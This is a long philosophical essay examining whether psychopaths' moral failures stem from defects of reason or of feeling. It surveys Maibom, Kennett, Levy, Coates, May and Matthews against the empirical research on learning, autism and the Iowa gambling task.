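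The reversal result fits less well, because telling people that there is a pattern to learn should help anyone who merely overlooks things, yet psychopaths do worse than others only when they know about it. The psychologist Inti Brazil and colleagues, who ran this experiment, also recorded the brain's electrical response to mistakes. In psychopaths, the early, automatic response was normal, but the later one, which accompanies conscious recognition of an error, was impaired. So psychopaths may adjust well enough automatically but have difficulty when they have to notice their errors and change course deliberately.

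Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 published and unpublished samples with 7,340 participants. They found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and poor response modulation, or a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. On the usual statistical assumptions, a randomly chosen psychopath would do worse than a randomly chosen non-psychopath about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect appeared on emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, as Newman's hypothesis predicts. It also appeared for both groups of psychopathic traits, so it is apparently not just a by-product of impulsivity.

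Smith and Lilienfeld also found signs of publication bias, which would mean the true effect is smaller. The size of the effect varied with the task, the measure of psychopathy and the participants' anxiety and race. Defenders of the hypothesis have objected to parts of the analysis, but Smith and Lilienfeld also doubt the hypothesis because several replicated findings about psychopaths are inconsistent with it. They think that, at least in its present form, it is unlikely to explain psychopathy as a whole.

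### Whether missing information is a failure of reason

Jurjako and Malatesti accept the experimental results but reject Maibom's interpretation of them. Her principle requires people to will only those means that are in their power. Bernard Williams imagined a person who orders a gin and tonic, is given petrol instead and drinks it. Her mistake isn't an error of reasoning, because she didn't know what was in the glass. According to Jurjako and Malatesti, psychopaths in these experiments may be in the same position. A player who doesn't notice that his odds have worsened isn't failing to act on something he knows.

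Other participants do notice, but this doesn't help Maibom, because a person can do worse than others on a test without being irrational. A blind person who chooses apples by taste is rational, even though she would fail a test that required choosing by colour. Jurjako and Malatesti also imagine a colour-blind person who has to respond to yellow circles and avoid red squares on a green screen. She does well at first because she can't see the squares. When the rewards switch, she makes more errors than other people, but nobody would call her irrational.

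Psychopaths do use the information when researchers make them pause and show them their earnings, so one could reply that it was available to them all along. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that information counts as available only if the person can use it in relevantly similar circumstances, and that the altered tasks are not similar enough because they engage different mental mechanisms. This is the weakest part of their case. A sensible gambler pauses to check how things are going without being told, and deciding when to look for more information seems to be part of reasoning well. If psychopaths could pause but don't, the colour-blind woman is a poor comparison, because she can't see red however hard she looks.

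Jurjako and Malatesti suggest recording what psychopaths say while they do the tasks. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex comment that the rewards have switched, and even tell themselves what to do, but keep choosing the losing option. They seem to have the information and fail to act on it. If psychopaths made similar comments, Maibom would have much better evidence that they are instrumentally irrational.

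The dispute also bears on criminal responsibility. Some writers would excuse psychopathic offenders because of such findings. Jurjako and Malatesti reply in *Neuropsychology and the Criminal Responsibility of Psychopaths* that an excuse would require rational incapacities that appear across contexts, and that the data don't show any that general.

Their objection, however, matters less to the debate about moral rationalism than it first seems. On Smith's definition, a fully rational agent has every relevant true belief, so a psychopath who misses important information is not fully rational even if he reasons flawlessly from the information he has. A rationalist about moral psychology can also say that reasoning produces bad moral verdicts when the reasoner lacks the relevant facts. Evidence that psychopaths miss these facts because they lack feeling would seriously weaken the rationalist's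 position.

Blair's later theory, the integrated emotion systems model, implies roughly this. According to the model, people learn which options to avoid partly by associating them with something bad, and psychopaths form such emotional associations poorly. Blair (2006) presents the model as an extension of older theories that psychopaths learn poorly from punishment. Those theories predict that psychopaths will make normal or even superior choices when only reward is involved. But Blair's group found that psychopaths made poor decisions based on reward as well as punishment.

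Prinz thinks that psychopaths lack the negative emotions through which children acquire morality by reward and punishment. As Wonderly reports, Maibom replies that learning from reward and punishment is itself a rational ability, so the emotional deficit could affect morality "through practical reason alone". But rats also learn this way, and few rationalists would want to say that morality comes from a capacity people share with rats. If reason includes all such learning, Maibom's rationalism is easier to defend but much closer to what Nichols and Blair believe.

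Newer experiments suggest that psychopathic traits don't all go with the same learning problem. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* (Dolan, 2025) reports on work by Dimana Atanassova and colleagues with 108 adults from the general population. Participants repeatedly chose between a familiar option and new ones, and either won and lost money or received personalised rewards and painful shocks. Those with more callous traits learned less from pain but more from the personalised rewards. Those with more manipulative traits learned less from those rewards.

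People with more antisocial traits instead expected the task to change faster than it did. Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* that a person should revise her expectations only a little after each surprise when her surroundings are stable, but a lot when they are changing quickly. Someone who wrongly thinks they are changing quickly will have trouble learning what leads to what.

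The antisocial participants' mistake looks like the kind of cognitive error Maibom's argument requires, but the callous participants' weak response to pain looks more like an emotional deficit, and callousness is the trait that most needs explaining. A review, *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, likewise links such emotional traits mainly to poor learning from punishment and loss. But Atanassova's participants were healthy volunteers who rated their own traits, so the pattern may not hold among prisoners who score above 30 on the PCL-R.

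### From narrow attention to moral failure

Maibom also has to explain how such modest deficits could lead to such serious wrongdoing. An average difference of 0.41 standard deviations means that many psychopaths do better on these tasks than many people who have never committed a serious crime. The disadvantage may disappear outside prison. In one community sample, adults with more psychopathic traits made marginally better decisions than others on a task involving risk, which the researchers had not expected.

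Narrow attention is also too general an explanation. It should make a person overlook his own interests as readily as other people's, and plenty of single-minded or absent-minded people forget appointments without becoming indifferent to hurting others. The robber also had to focus on the petrol station attendant to hit him. He may not have thought about what the blow would be like for the attendant, but that could be because he didn't care. People tend to notice what matters to them, as a parent picks out her own child's cry in a noisy playground. So a lack of concern could cause narrow attention rather than result from it.

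Maibom's mechanism best explains impulsive acts, when a psychopath is in the middle of pursuing something he wants. But psychopaths are also known for planning violence as a means to an end, and planning gives them time to consider the victim. The robber's inattention during the robbery also doesn't explain why he feels no remorse after the party, when he no longer has a goal holding his attention.

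The mechanism also explains little about how psychopaths judge. When an interviewer asks whether one pupil may hit another, the victim is the subject of the question and the psychopath has no competing goal, except perhaps to impress the interviewer. Narrow attention alone gives no reason to expect him to answer badly. If psychopaths do fail the moral/conventional task, Maibom needs some further defect to explain it. If they pass, her account has the advantage that it can explain how people who know the rules still break them when they want something. But rationalists would then hardly need her account to answer Nichols, whose argument depends on psychopaths judging badly.

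By 2018, Maibom had become more cautious. She still thought that problems with attention and fear contribute to psychopaths' immoral behaviour, and she suggested that several small, specific deficits can together have large effects. That reasonably answers the complaint about size, but doesn't explain why the effects should be moral ones. She no longer treated psychopaths as simply lacking some capacity, however. They respond normally to many direct threats, such as a pointed gun, and can learn from punishment in simple situations. She also thought it unclear which side the evidence on fear supports. Fear is an emotion, but it helps people make good decisions, and sentimentalists don't usually base morality on it.

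Maibom concluded that both emotional and decision-making problems lead psychopaths to break moral rules, and that philosophers should stop trying to fit the findings into a contest between Hume and Kant. She also doubted Kennett's stronger rationalist claim that psychopaths don't understand what ends are or what reasons ends provide, because their learning problems are too subtle and specific to support it.

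## Kennett: psychopaths lack concern for reasons, not just empathy

Kennett's claim about ends, which Maibom came to doubt, grew out of an earlier comparison between psychopaths and autistic people. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), she argues that the moral thinking of autistic people supports a Kantian account of moral agency, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, over a Humean one. Kant attributed this ability to reason, while Hume attributed it to sympathy, the capacity to pick up and respond to other people's feelings, which is roughly what psychologists now call empathy.

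### The comparison with autism

A common explanation of why psychopaths are amoral is that they lack empathy. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, reconstructs Kennett's argument against it:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are amoral.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopaths are amoral.

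"Amoral" here means without moral agency, so an amoral person is not the same as an amoralist.

Kennett limits the argument to autistic people without severe intellectual or language impairments. By empathy she means imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to share that person's feelings as a result. She notes that the clinical literature on both autistic people and psychopaths describes people who tend to treat others as tools, have weak emotional ties and find friendship difficult. Autistic people are worse at reading other people's intentions, which psychopaths do well.

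Kennett's evidence that autistic people can be moral agents comes largely from their own accounts of themselves. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, describes having to work out a separate "translation code" for every person. Sinclair once met someone who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but didn't know what to do, and only gradually realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair was moved by an explicit concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

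Temple Grandin, who is also autistic, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she keeps something like a library of videotapes in her head, showing how people behave in different situations. She replays them until she can predict what someone will do. Kennett calls this method "cold" because it relies on intellect and does not require emotion.

According to Kennett, these people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack, and this explains the moral difference between the two groups.

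### What reverence for reason is

For Kant, people act from duty when they do something because they think morality requires it. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* gives the example of a friend who visits you in hospital and says he didn't feel like coming but thought it was the right thing to do. Most of us would prefer a friend who wanted to come, but Kantians don't think virtue strictly requires warm feelings. Some neurodiverse people therefore count as virtuous on Kant's view but not on Aristotle's.

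Reverence for reason may sound like a feeling of awe at the moral law. Scholten van Aschat (2025), in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*, explains that Kennett means a disposition instead. Empathy is also a disposition, since an empathic person isn't sharing somebody's pain all the time. Someone with reverence for reason tends to ask whether there is good reason for what she is doing, and feels bound by the answer even when she would rather do something else. When her conduct conflicts with her principles, the conflict itself makes her uncomfortable. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Kennett thinks many autistic people feel it strongly, while psychopaths contradict themselves without seeming to mind. (With Cordelia Fine, she also points to psychopaths' odd use of moral language.)

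Deigh's egoist is consistent too, so morality requires more than caring about consistency. Kennett therefore adds that autistic people can come to see other people's interests as "reason-giving in the same way as one's own" (quoted in Driver 2010, *Caring and Empathy*). Kant argued that reason requires us to see them this way. I regard myself as valuable in my own right because I am a rational being who directs my own life. Other people are rational beings too, so I have to regard them the same way. But the egoist can reply that he values himself because he is himself, not because he is rational, and it is hard to find a contradiction in that.

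Kennett explains psychopathy as a lack of reverence for reason. If psychopaths disregard only other people's interests, this explanation only redescribes their callousness. Kennett needs evidence that they are also careless about reasons when their own interests are at stake.

### Psychopaths' own ends

Kennett thinks there is plenty of such evidence. Wonderly summarises her view that psychopaths are, at best, rational about means in the short term. They have no coherent long-term goals, and they often use grossly disproportionate means to get what they want now. A psychopath might decide to become a professional athlete and, later the same day, a doctor, without training for either. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, mentions a prisoner who said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs.

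Having an end, unlike merely wishing for something, involves having reasons to act. A student who has made it her end to become a surgeon has a reason to study tonight, to turn down some invitations and to carry on when she is bored. Someone who says he is going to be a surgeon but sees no reason to do any of these things hasn't understood what it is to have an end. This is what Kennett means when she says that psychopaths don't properly grasp ends or the reasons ends create. If she is right, psychopaths' own ends barely give them reasons, so it's not surprising that other people's ends give them none.

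However, the prisoner's four careers are weak evidence for this. Pathological lying is on Hare's checklist, and a bored prisoner may tell an interviewer all sorts of things. Psychopaths who manipulate people also seem to grasp that having an end gives them reasons. A swindler who spends weeks winning a widow's trust before asking for money is doing something tedious now to get something he wants later. Kennett could reply that such schemes are short compared with a career. But then psychopaths would seem to have trouble keeping distant ends in mind, which is a much smaller defect than not knowing what an end is.

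### The reply to Nichols

In 2006, Kennett used this picture of psychopaths to answer Nichols. According to Wonderly, Kennett holds that rationalists are committed only to the claims that certain rational capacities are essential to moral agency and that moral judgments are judgments about reasons. The first is weaker than the psychological claim, because it allows feelings to be essential too. The second is close to the conceptual claim.

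Nichols's evidence about real psychopaths doesn't refute either commitment. To show that rational capacities are not essential to moral agency, he would need to find moral agents who lack them. Psychopaths could show, at most, that rational capacities aren't sufficient. Rationalism is easier to defend if it claims only that these capacities are necessary, but that is a more modest view than Kennett's in 2002, when, on Bollard's reading, she held that reverence for reason was sufficient for moral agency. Nichols could accept much of the modest version, since his theory requires people to learn and apply rules.

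Kennett also denies that the emotional and rational deficits are rival explanations of psychopathy. Gerrans and Kennett, in *Is cognitive penetrability the mark of the moral?*, summarise her suggestion that a child's weak emotional responses may prevent her from developing deliberation and self-control. Blair holds that another child's crying trains a girl not to snatch, whereas Kennett suggests it may alert her that she needs to stop and think. A child who never gets this signal has less practice at doing so, and may grow up impulsive as well as callous.

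Kennett supports a link between reason and morality by pointing out that children start to reflect on reasons and control themselves at around the age when they start to draw the moral/conventional distinction. But children learn many other things at around that age, and if three-year-olds with no long-term plans can draw the distinction, it is hard to see why poor planning should prevent an adult from drawing it.

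The conceptual claim is easier to defend. Gerrans and Kennett discuss an experiment on people who had been hypnotized to feel disgust at a neutral word. When the word appeared in a story, they condemned admirable characters. Prinz thinks this shows that a feeling can be enough for a moral judgment. Karen Jones replies by describing a woman who accepts that her verdict is entirely due to hypnotic disgust at the word "often" but refuses to withdraw it. This woman doesn't seem to understand what a moral judgment is. So even if feelings cause many of our verdicts, we may still think those verdicts need to be justified by reasons.

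Neither of Kennett's commitments includes the substantive claim that reason requires what morality requires. Her account of psychopaths helps rationalists defend that claim against Zarpentine, because people who can't manage their own ends are poor examples of fully rational agents who fail to converge with the rest of us. But it gives no positive reason to think that fully rational agents would converge.

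### Whether both groups lack empathy

Bollard mainly objects to the premise that psychopaths and autistic people share a lack of empathy. On Kennett's definition, shared feeling results from imagining another person's state of mind, so anyone who has trouble imagining it should also lack the feeling. But autistic people often respond emotionally once they know what someone else is going through.

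Bollard cites the research on autistic children that Nichols used. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues found something similar in adults with Asperger syndrome. These adults did significantly worse than a comparison group at working out what people in photographs were feeling. But when the researchers told them the right answers, their emotional reactions were about as strong as the comparison group's.

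Bollard also describes Jerry, an autistic boy of 14 who disappeared while his family was visiting a Mexican border town. They searched frantically all day. He had walked ten miles back to their hotel, and it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would worry. Sinclair calls this sort of thing "not understanding rather than not caring". Psychopaths have the opposite problem. In a study by Blair and colleagues, 25 psychopaths were as good as 25 other people at inferring what characters in stories were thinking, but psychopaths' bodies respond unusually weakly to signs of distress.

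It may also be misleading to attribute all the misunderstanding to autistic people. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people, and that this weakens their own moral agency when they deal with them. If so, some of what looks like a lack of empathy in autistic people comes from the two groups not understanding each other well.

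Bollard's objection is a serious problem for Kennett's 2002 argument. If autistic people feel concern for others and psychopaths don't, then that concern may explain the moral difference, and step 4 doesn't follow. A Humean can even claim autism as support, because the group that feels for other people is the one that has moral agency. But the objection doesn't show that Kennett's explanation is wrong. Autistic people may have both concern for others and reverence for reason, in which case comparing them with psychopaths doesn't show which one matters.

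### Duty, compassion or a love of order

Kennett's conclusion could still hold if autistic people did the right thing for reasons that had nothing to do with compassion, but Bollard doubts that her cases establish this. Grandin may study people's behaviour simply to make the world less confusing. Sinclair may have touched the crying person out of duty, compassion, or a wish to do what people normally do when someone cries. The sentimentalist Michael Slote, whom Driver discusses, likewise suspects that Kennett's examples show a desire to fit in or please.

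The wish to fit in doesn't fully explain autistic people's moral concern. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* points out that they generally care about being able to justify their actions to others, yet depend less than most people on others' approval of particular judgments. A certain rigidity about moral rules can keep them from following people who apply those rules in questionable ways. Someone who mainly wanted to please would go along with the group.

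McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, explains this rigidity differently. She agrees with Kennett that people can be moral agents without much empathy, but traces their agency to other feelings. According to Scholten van Aschat, McGeer holds that people have three kinds of concern beyond self-interest: for the well-being of others, for their place in society, and for what she calls "cosmic" structure and position, which Scholten van Aschat takes to include abstract standards such as justice. Autistic people may have an especially strong concern for order. Reason helps people control their impulses, appreciate larger ends and work out how to reach them, but feeling determines which of those ends they care about most.

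McGeer's account fits the facts about rule-following at least as well as Kennett's does, but it doesn't easily explain what makes a concern for order moral. A man who gets upset when trains run late or someone moves his books has a strong concern for order, but nobody would call him a moral agent because of it. If McGeer says the concern must be for an order that people have good reason to value, she comes close to Kennett's position. Maibom similarly objects that McGeer presents herself as a sentimentalist but ends up defending rationalism.

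Kennett faces the same difficulty from the other side, because she has to show that autistic people respect the reasons behind moral rules and don't merely like rules. Deigh thinks she hasn't justified this. One test would be whether they give up a bad rule once someone explains what is wrong with it. A person who cares about reasons should be willing to, while one who only likes order should want to keep the rule. Kennett says that autistic people often are willing to change their principles when given such an explanation. But if the explanation is that the rule hurts somebody, compassion would also lead them to change. The most useful cases would be ones in which nobody suffers, such as giving back the extra change from a supermarket till or refusing to cheat in a game when no one would know.

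Even these cases might not persuade a sentimentalist like Driver. She thinks moral agency requires caring about doing the right thing and being able to reflect on and correct one's own feelings, but not catching other people's emotions. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to suppress such feelings, or they would overwhelm her. On Driver's account, autistic people care in the right way and only have difficulty getting the information they need.

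Caring about doing the right thing sounds very much like reverence for reason, but Driver thinks all motivation ultimately rests on desires that reason didn't produce, while Kennett thinks that recognising a reason can itself move a person who is receptive to reasons. Autistic people who return the extra change would behave the same way on either view. So I don't think even the most careful comparison between autism and psychopathy could settle this part of the dispute between Hume and Kant.

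Bollard sides with Kant but wants to give feeling a bigger role. Kant thought we should cultivate compassion, and seek out the poor and visit sickrooms instead of avoiding them. Bollard argues that compassion makes us aware of facts that call for moral thought. The philosopher Barbara Herman points out that if you don't see that someone is in pain, you won't be much help to them, however good your principles are. On Bollard's view, psychopaths lack the feeling that would make them notice such facts, so they never ask what duty requires.

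This works better for people who fail to notice pain than for psychopaths, who often notice it and carry on. A psychopath who threatens someone with a knife knows that his victim is terrified, and relies on it. If Grandin can use cold methods to find out what other people need, a psychopath's excellent mind-reading should give him the same information. He lacks any sense that the victim's terror matters. Bollard can say that compassion normally supplies this sense, but then compassion does more than inform us, and her view is less Kantian than she intends.

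### Other people's plans

Levy connects psychopaths' trouble with long-term ends to their treatment of other people. He draws on work by Kennett and Steve Matthews about mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones as things that happen to oneself. He argues that some psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders because they can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer.

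Levy adopts the view that a person is a being who thinks of herself as continuing through time and has her own plans and projects. Killing her is especially bad because it ends those plans, and injuring her usually interferes with them. Levy thinks understanding this requires much the same abilities as having plans oneself. Someone largely stuck in the present will therefore have only a limited idea of what a person is. He can intend to cause pain, as people can with an animal, but he can't intend to wreck a life, because he doesn't really understand what that would be.

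The evidence that psychopaths are stuck in the present is suggestive at best. In two studies they remembered emotional material less well than other people, but Levy accepts that this may be because the material moved them less. In another study, people who felt trapped in the present remembered less about their own lives and scored higher on a scale of callous and manipulative traits, but the researchers didn't study psychopaths directly.

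Levy also quotes a murderer who said that his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life". This is a bizarre thing to say about a dead man, who can't use the lesson. Perhaps the murderer didn't understand what he had taken from his victim, or perhaps he understood and was joking.

Levy's step from having few plans to not understanding other people's plans is also doubtful. I can't play the piano, but I can understand what a pianist loses when she breaks her hand. Swindlers have to understand their victims' plans quite well to exploit them, for instance by offering a couple a safe investment for their retirement. And a poor grasp of personhood would not explain why psychopaths are so untroubled by others' physical pain. Most people would be horrified at the thought of kicking a dog, even though they don't think dogs are persons in Levy's sense.

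Whether poor mental time travel is a defect of reason depends on whether it undermines planning and self-control. A man who can't vividly imagine next year may still know that he will be alive then and will need money. Levy suggests that vivid imagination helps us resist immediate rewards by letting us feel now some of the satisfaction we expect later. If so, part of what the man lacks is a feeling about his own future. But Kennett says that someone who can't guide himself by planning and self-control is not a rational agent. By that standard, a man who can't do this has a rational defect, even if weak imagination or weak feeling is the cause.

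That gives Kennett some support, but only for some psychopaths. Levy accepts that the problem may be limited to lower-functioning ones, because others seem to carry out long-term plans. If those people can manage their own futures and are still callous, neither poor planning nor a limited understanding of personhood explains their callousness.

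## Views on which reasoning well requires feeling

Kennett counts a man's inability to plan as a defect of reason, even if it comes from weak feeling about his own future. Coates defends moral rationalism in general in a similar way. He starts with evidence that psychopaths behave immorally because of deficits in affect, the felt side of emotion, rather than bad reasoning. Critics can use this evidence against rationalism's substantive claim, since norms that people with sound reason ignore don't look like norms of reason.

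A rationalist could reply, as Maibom does, that psychopaths' reason is defective. Coates thinks a better reply is that affect is involved in responding to rational norms. A psychopath who feels nothing at his victim's terror may then be failing to respond to a reason, and his emotional deficit is also a rational one. This reply avoids Maibom's problem of explaining serious crimes by modest deficits in learning, because it doesn't require psychopaths to do badly at card games. But it needs some evidence that people must feel in order to act on reasons, which Coates takes from Damasio.

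### Damasio's patients

Elliot, one of Damasio's patients, suffered frontal lobe damage during surgery to remove a brain tumour. May writes in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* that Elliot stayed intelligent in many ways but could no longer plan or manage his time, and that his employer eventually fired him. Another patient, Tammy Myers, damaged a nearby part of her brain in a motorcycle accident. She often spends all day on the sofa because she finds it agonising to decide what to do next.

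Damasio explains such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out well or badly, the body reacts, and the brain associates that reaction with that kind of choice. When a similar choice comes up later, some of the feeling returns and marks the option as attractive or dangerous. Dunn and Lawrence describe these markers as bodily signals that help regulate decisions under uncertainty, and say that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex brings them together. Elliot can list his options and their consequences as well as anyone, but no option feels better than the others.

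Damasio's group designed the Iowa gambling task to study patients with prefrontal damage, and psychopaths also did badly on it. Nobody tells the players that the two decks with the bigger wins lose money in the long run. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the researchers measured how much players sweated and asked them during the game what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, and to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this sweating response, and some of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

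Those last patients matter most to Coates. They know they have a reason to change decks but don't act on it, apparently because they lack a feeling. Almost everybody agrees that it is irrational for a person who wants to win to keep choosing a deck he knows will lose. So the patients' emotional deficit looks like a deficit in rationality too.

### Criticism of the gambling task

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that healthy players knew more than the 1997 study had detected. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they thought the original questions were too vague. They instead asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and estimate what the deck paid on average. Players knew quite early which decks were good, and they reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. They might therefore have played well because of what they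 knew, without help from unconscious hunches.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no sweating. Maia and McClelland's results therefore can't show whether the bodily signals came before or after the knowledge. Bechara and colleagues also welcomed the finding that players knew more than they acted on, because the hypothesis is about what happens between knowing and acting. The reply is also a good one for Coates, who needs feeling to help people respond to reasons, even if they discover those reasons by calculation.

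Another criticism is more awkward for him. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that it is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices. If players sweat because they have already settled on a risky card, the feeling didn't cause the choice. The same article reports that defenders also appeal to other kinds of data.

The other criticism is that healthy players often choose badly too. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* explains that deck B, one of the two losing decks, wins nine times out of ten but has a single large loss that wipes out the gains. Many studies have found that healthy people like deck B, and *Immediate gain is long-term loss* reports that in one study involving Bechara they preferred it to all the others. So a poor score isn't a reliable sign of missing emotion, either in brain-damaged patients or in psychopaths. Normal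 feelings may even have contributed to the healthy players' bad choices, by making them comfortable with a deck that nearly always pays.

Damasio's claims about the body are also disputed. He once described a squirrel that sees a cat, is jolted by its bodily state and runs without weighing its options. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects this picture and describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion as overwhelming. Coates's defence, however, would work just as well if the brain produced the necessary feelings without bodily responses such as sweating palms.

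### From gambling to cruelty

The larger problem for Coates is that Damasio's patients are not much like psychopaths. May points out that adults with this kind of damage are neither callous nor remorseless, and their bad decisions need not harm anyone else. He also retells one of Hare's cases, in which a burglar beat an elderly man unconscious because he wouldn't "shut up", then napped on the man's sofa until the police woke him. The burglar had no trouble deciding what to do, unlike Tammy Myers, who is stuck on her sofa because she can't decide.

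Coates could answer that psychopaths lack the particular feelings, such as compassion and guilt, through which people respond to moral reasons. But the gambling task is about players' feelings towards their own gains and losses, so it can't show that compassion is a response to a reason. Someone with no sense of humour also has an emotional deficit and doesn't respond to what makes a joke good, but nobody would call him irrational. We count the gambler's missing feeling as a rational defect because we already think he has reason to stop losing money. To say the same about the burglar, we would already have to think that reason requires him to care about the old man, which is the claim in dispute.

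That doesn't defeat Coates's argument, since Coates only has to defend rationalism against an objection. If people need feeling to respond to reasons, critics can't infer from psychopaths' lack of feeling that their reason is intact. But a sentimentalist can still doubt that reason requires morality.

### May on feeling and inference

May defends the psychological claim, that moral judgments come from our rational capacities, and he agrees that feeling and inference are hard to separate in the brain. He denies that this helps sentimentalists, because feeling seems to assist thought of every kind. People with Capgras syndrome, for example, see a relative's face without the usual feeling of familiarity and conclude that the person is an impostor. If people need feeling even to recognise their own families, its presence in moral judgment doesn't make morality special. Traditional sentimentalists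 such as Hume thought that moral judgments need feelings in a way that judgments about geography don't.

The feelings that assist thought in this way are mostly faint and unconscious. May thinks that full moral emotions, such as compassion and indignation, more often follow a moral judgment than cause it. In one set of experiments, recordings of brain activity suggested that people judged an act to be immoral milliseconds before they judged it to be disgusting. People who give up meat for moral reasons also seem more likely to become disgusted by it than those who give it up for their health. The finding about vegetarians is better evidence, because people in the experiments might have felt disgust well before they classified the act as disgusting.

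May also argues that moral judgment relies on abilities that have many other uses. Suppose Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is poison, but it is only sugar. People condemn her although nobody gets hurt, so they must be judging her intention. A brain region that helps people work out what others are thinking is especially active when they consider such cases. When researchers disrupted this region with magnetic stimulation, people judged failed attempts at harm less harshly. The ability to work out what others are thinking also helps a footballer figure out how to intimidate an opponent.

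Antti Kauppinen, in *What Is Sentimentalism?* (2019), objects that evidence of this kind concerns only the facts of the case. Hume agreed that people often have to reason carefully about what someone did and intended before they can judge him, but he denied that such reasoning is enough to reach a verdict. Somebody who concludes that Grace meant to poison her friend has yet to conclude that she did wrong, and Kauppinen thinks May hasn't shown that people take this further step by reasoning.

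Kauppinen also thinks that May counts too much as inference. On a common account, a person who infers something starts from beliefs, reaches a conclusion and at least tacitly accepts that the conclusion follows. May suggests that we infer that an object is furniture from its resemblance to sofas, chairs and tables. Kauppinen replies that we must already be able to recognise furniture to see that the object resembles those things in the relevant way. We could recognise wrongdoing in the same way, without inference. If so, the speed and complexity of moral intuitions are no evidence that they come from reasoning. May could concede the point about furniture and still insist that people infer Grace's intention, but he would then need something else to close the gap that Hume saw.

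General principles seem the obvious way to reach moral judgments without relying on feeling. From "Grace tried to poison her friend" and "Trying to poison people is wrong", anyone can infer that Grace did wrong. Kauppinen asks where the second premise comes from. May allows that moral beliefs might support one another without a foundation, or that some basic ones might not depend on feeling. Both positions are coherent, but neither is a finding about how people come to hold their principles.

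Kauppinen prefers an explanation he finds in Adam Smith, who thought that people reach most moral judgments by applying general rules, but that the first perceptions of right and wrong could not have come from reason. Social animals have good evolutionary reasons to react badly to cheating, or to a companion who grabs too much of the food, and human moral codes condemn much the same behaviour. Kauppinen says that for a rationalist this is a coincidence. But it may not be a very surprising one, because cheating undermines cooperation, which could explain both why animals evolved to resent it and why people who think about how to live together forbid it.

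### Benevolence as part of reason

Eric Matthews, in a chapter of the collection *Being Amoral* (2014), ties reason more closely to feeling than Coates or May does. He draws on Philippa Foot, who evaluated human choices partly by what human beings need, much as we might call a wolf defective if it eats with the pack but never joins the hunt. Matthews holds that an action is rational only if the agent has good reasons for it, and that good reasons must make sense in light of needs that human beings typically share. He concludes that moral rationality depends on empathy, the capacity to develop benevolent feelings and a resistance to causing harm.

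Matthews applies this to the man who robbed a petrol station because he didn't want to walk home for his wallet. While Maibom looks for a mistake in the robber's planning, Matthews can say that avoiding a walk is no good reason to beat someone unconscious, even if the plan works. Some psychopaths are irrational in other ways, but he thinks the failure of moral rationality is central to the condition.

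This captures something that Maibom's explanation misses, since most people would find the robbery appalling even if he had got away with it. But "irrational" now covers what others would simply call cruel. An egoist can agree that people generally need each other's help and still ask why he should care about anyone else's needs. Matthews can reply that asking this is a symptom of the defect, but that won't persuade the egoist.

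In a review of *Being Amoral*, Kennett criticizes Matthews for rejecting Kant after considering only one version of his basic principle, the test of whether everyone could act on one's plan. Another version requires us to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, which rules out the robbery directly. Kant also wrote that nature gave human beings fellow feeling to help them do what the thought of duty alone would not accomplish. Kennett concludes that the two traditions are closer than Matthews supposes. They still differ on whether feeling helps people follow reason or partly determines what counts as a reason for them.

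### Whether any finding could count against rationalism

Kennett warns in the same review that "lack of empathy" can become a label for whatever psychopaths lack. "Rational defect" could easily become a similar label. If a rationalist calls every emotional abnormality that leads to wrongdoing a failure of reason, no discovery about psychopaths could count for or against rationalism. Zarpentine warns Smith against much the same mistake, that of building the right moral beliefs into the definition of full rationality.

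May's version does make a prediction that could prove false. Brain damage can disable one narrow area of thought. After a stroke, for example, some people can name animals but not fruit and vegetables. May predicts that nobody will lose moral judgment alone in this way, and thinks psychopaths' trouble with attention, learning and self-assessment fits the prediction. Someone who lacked certain emotions and couldn't judge right and wrong, but who planned, learned and understood other people perfectly well, would be strong evidence against his view. The most useful psychopaths to study are therefore those with the fewest other problems, but prison samples are likely to miss them.

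To test Coates's view, researchers would need to look at norms that both sides accept as rational, such as taking the necessary means to one's ends. If the feelings psychopaths lack also help people follow those norms, Coates has independent grounds for calling the lack a deficit in rationality. If callous people follow the norms as well as everyone else, the comparison with Damasio's patients fails. Coates could still argue that compassion is the special feeling through which people respond to moral reasons, but he could no longer cite the gambling task as support.

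Experiments are less likely to undermine Matthews's view, because it rests on an account of what human beings need. A philosophical theory of reasons doesn't have to be testable in experiments on prisoners. But someone who holds such a theory can't cite psychopathy as evidence for it, since he would call psychopaths irrational however well they reasoned about everything else.

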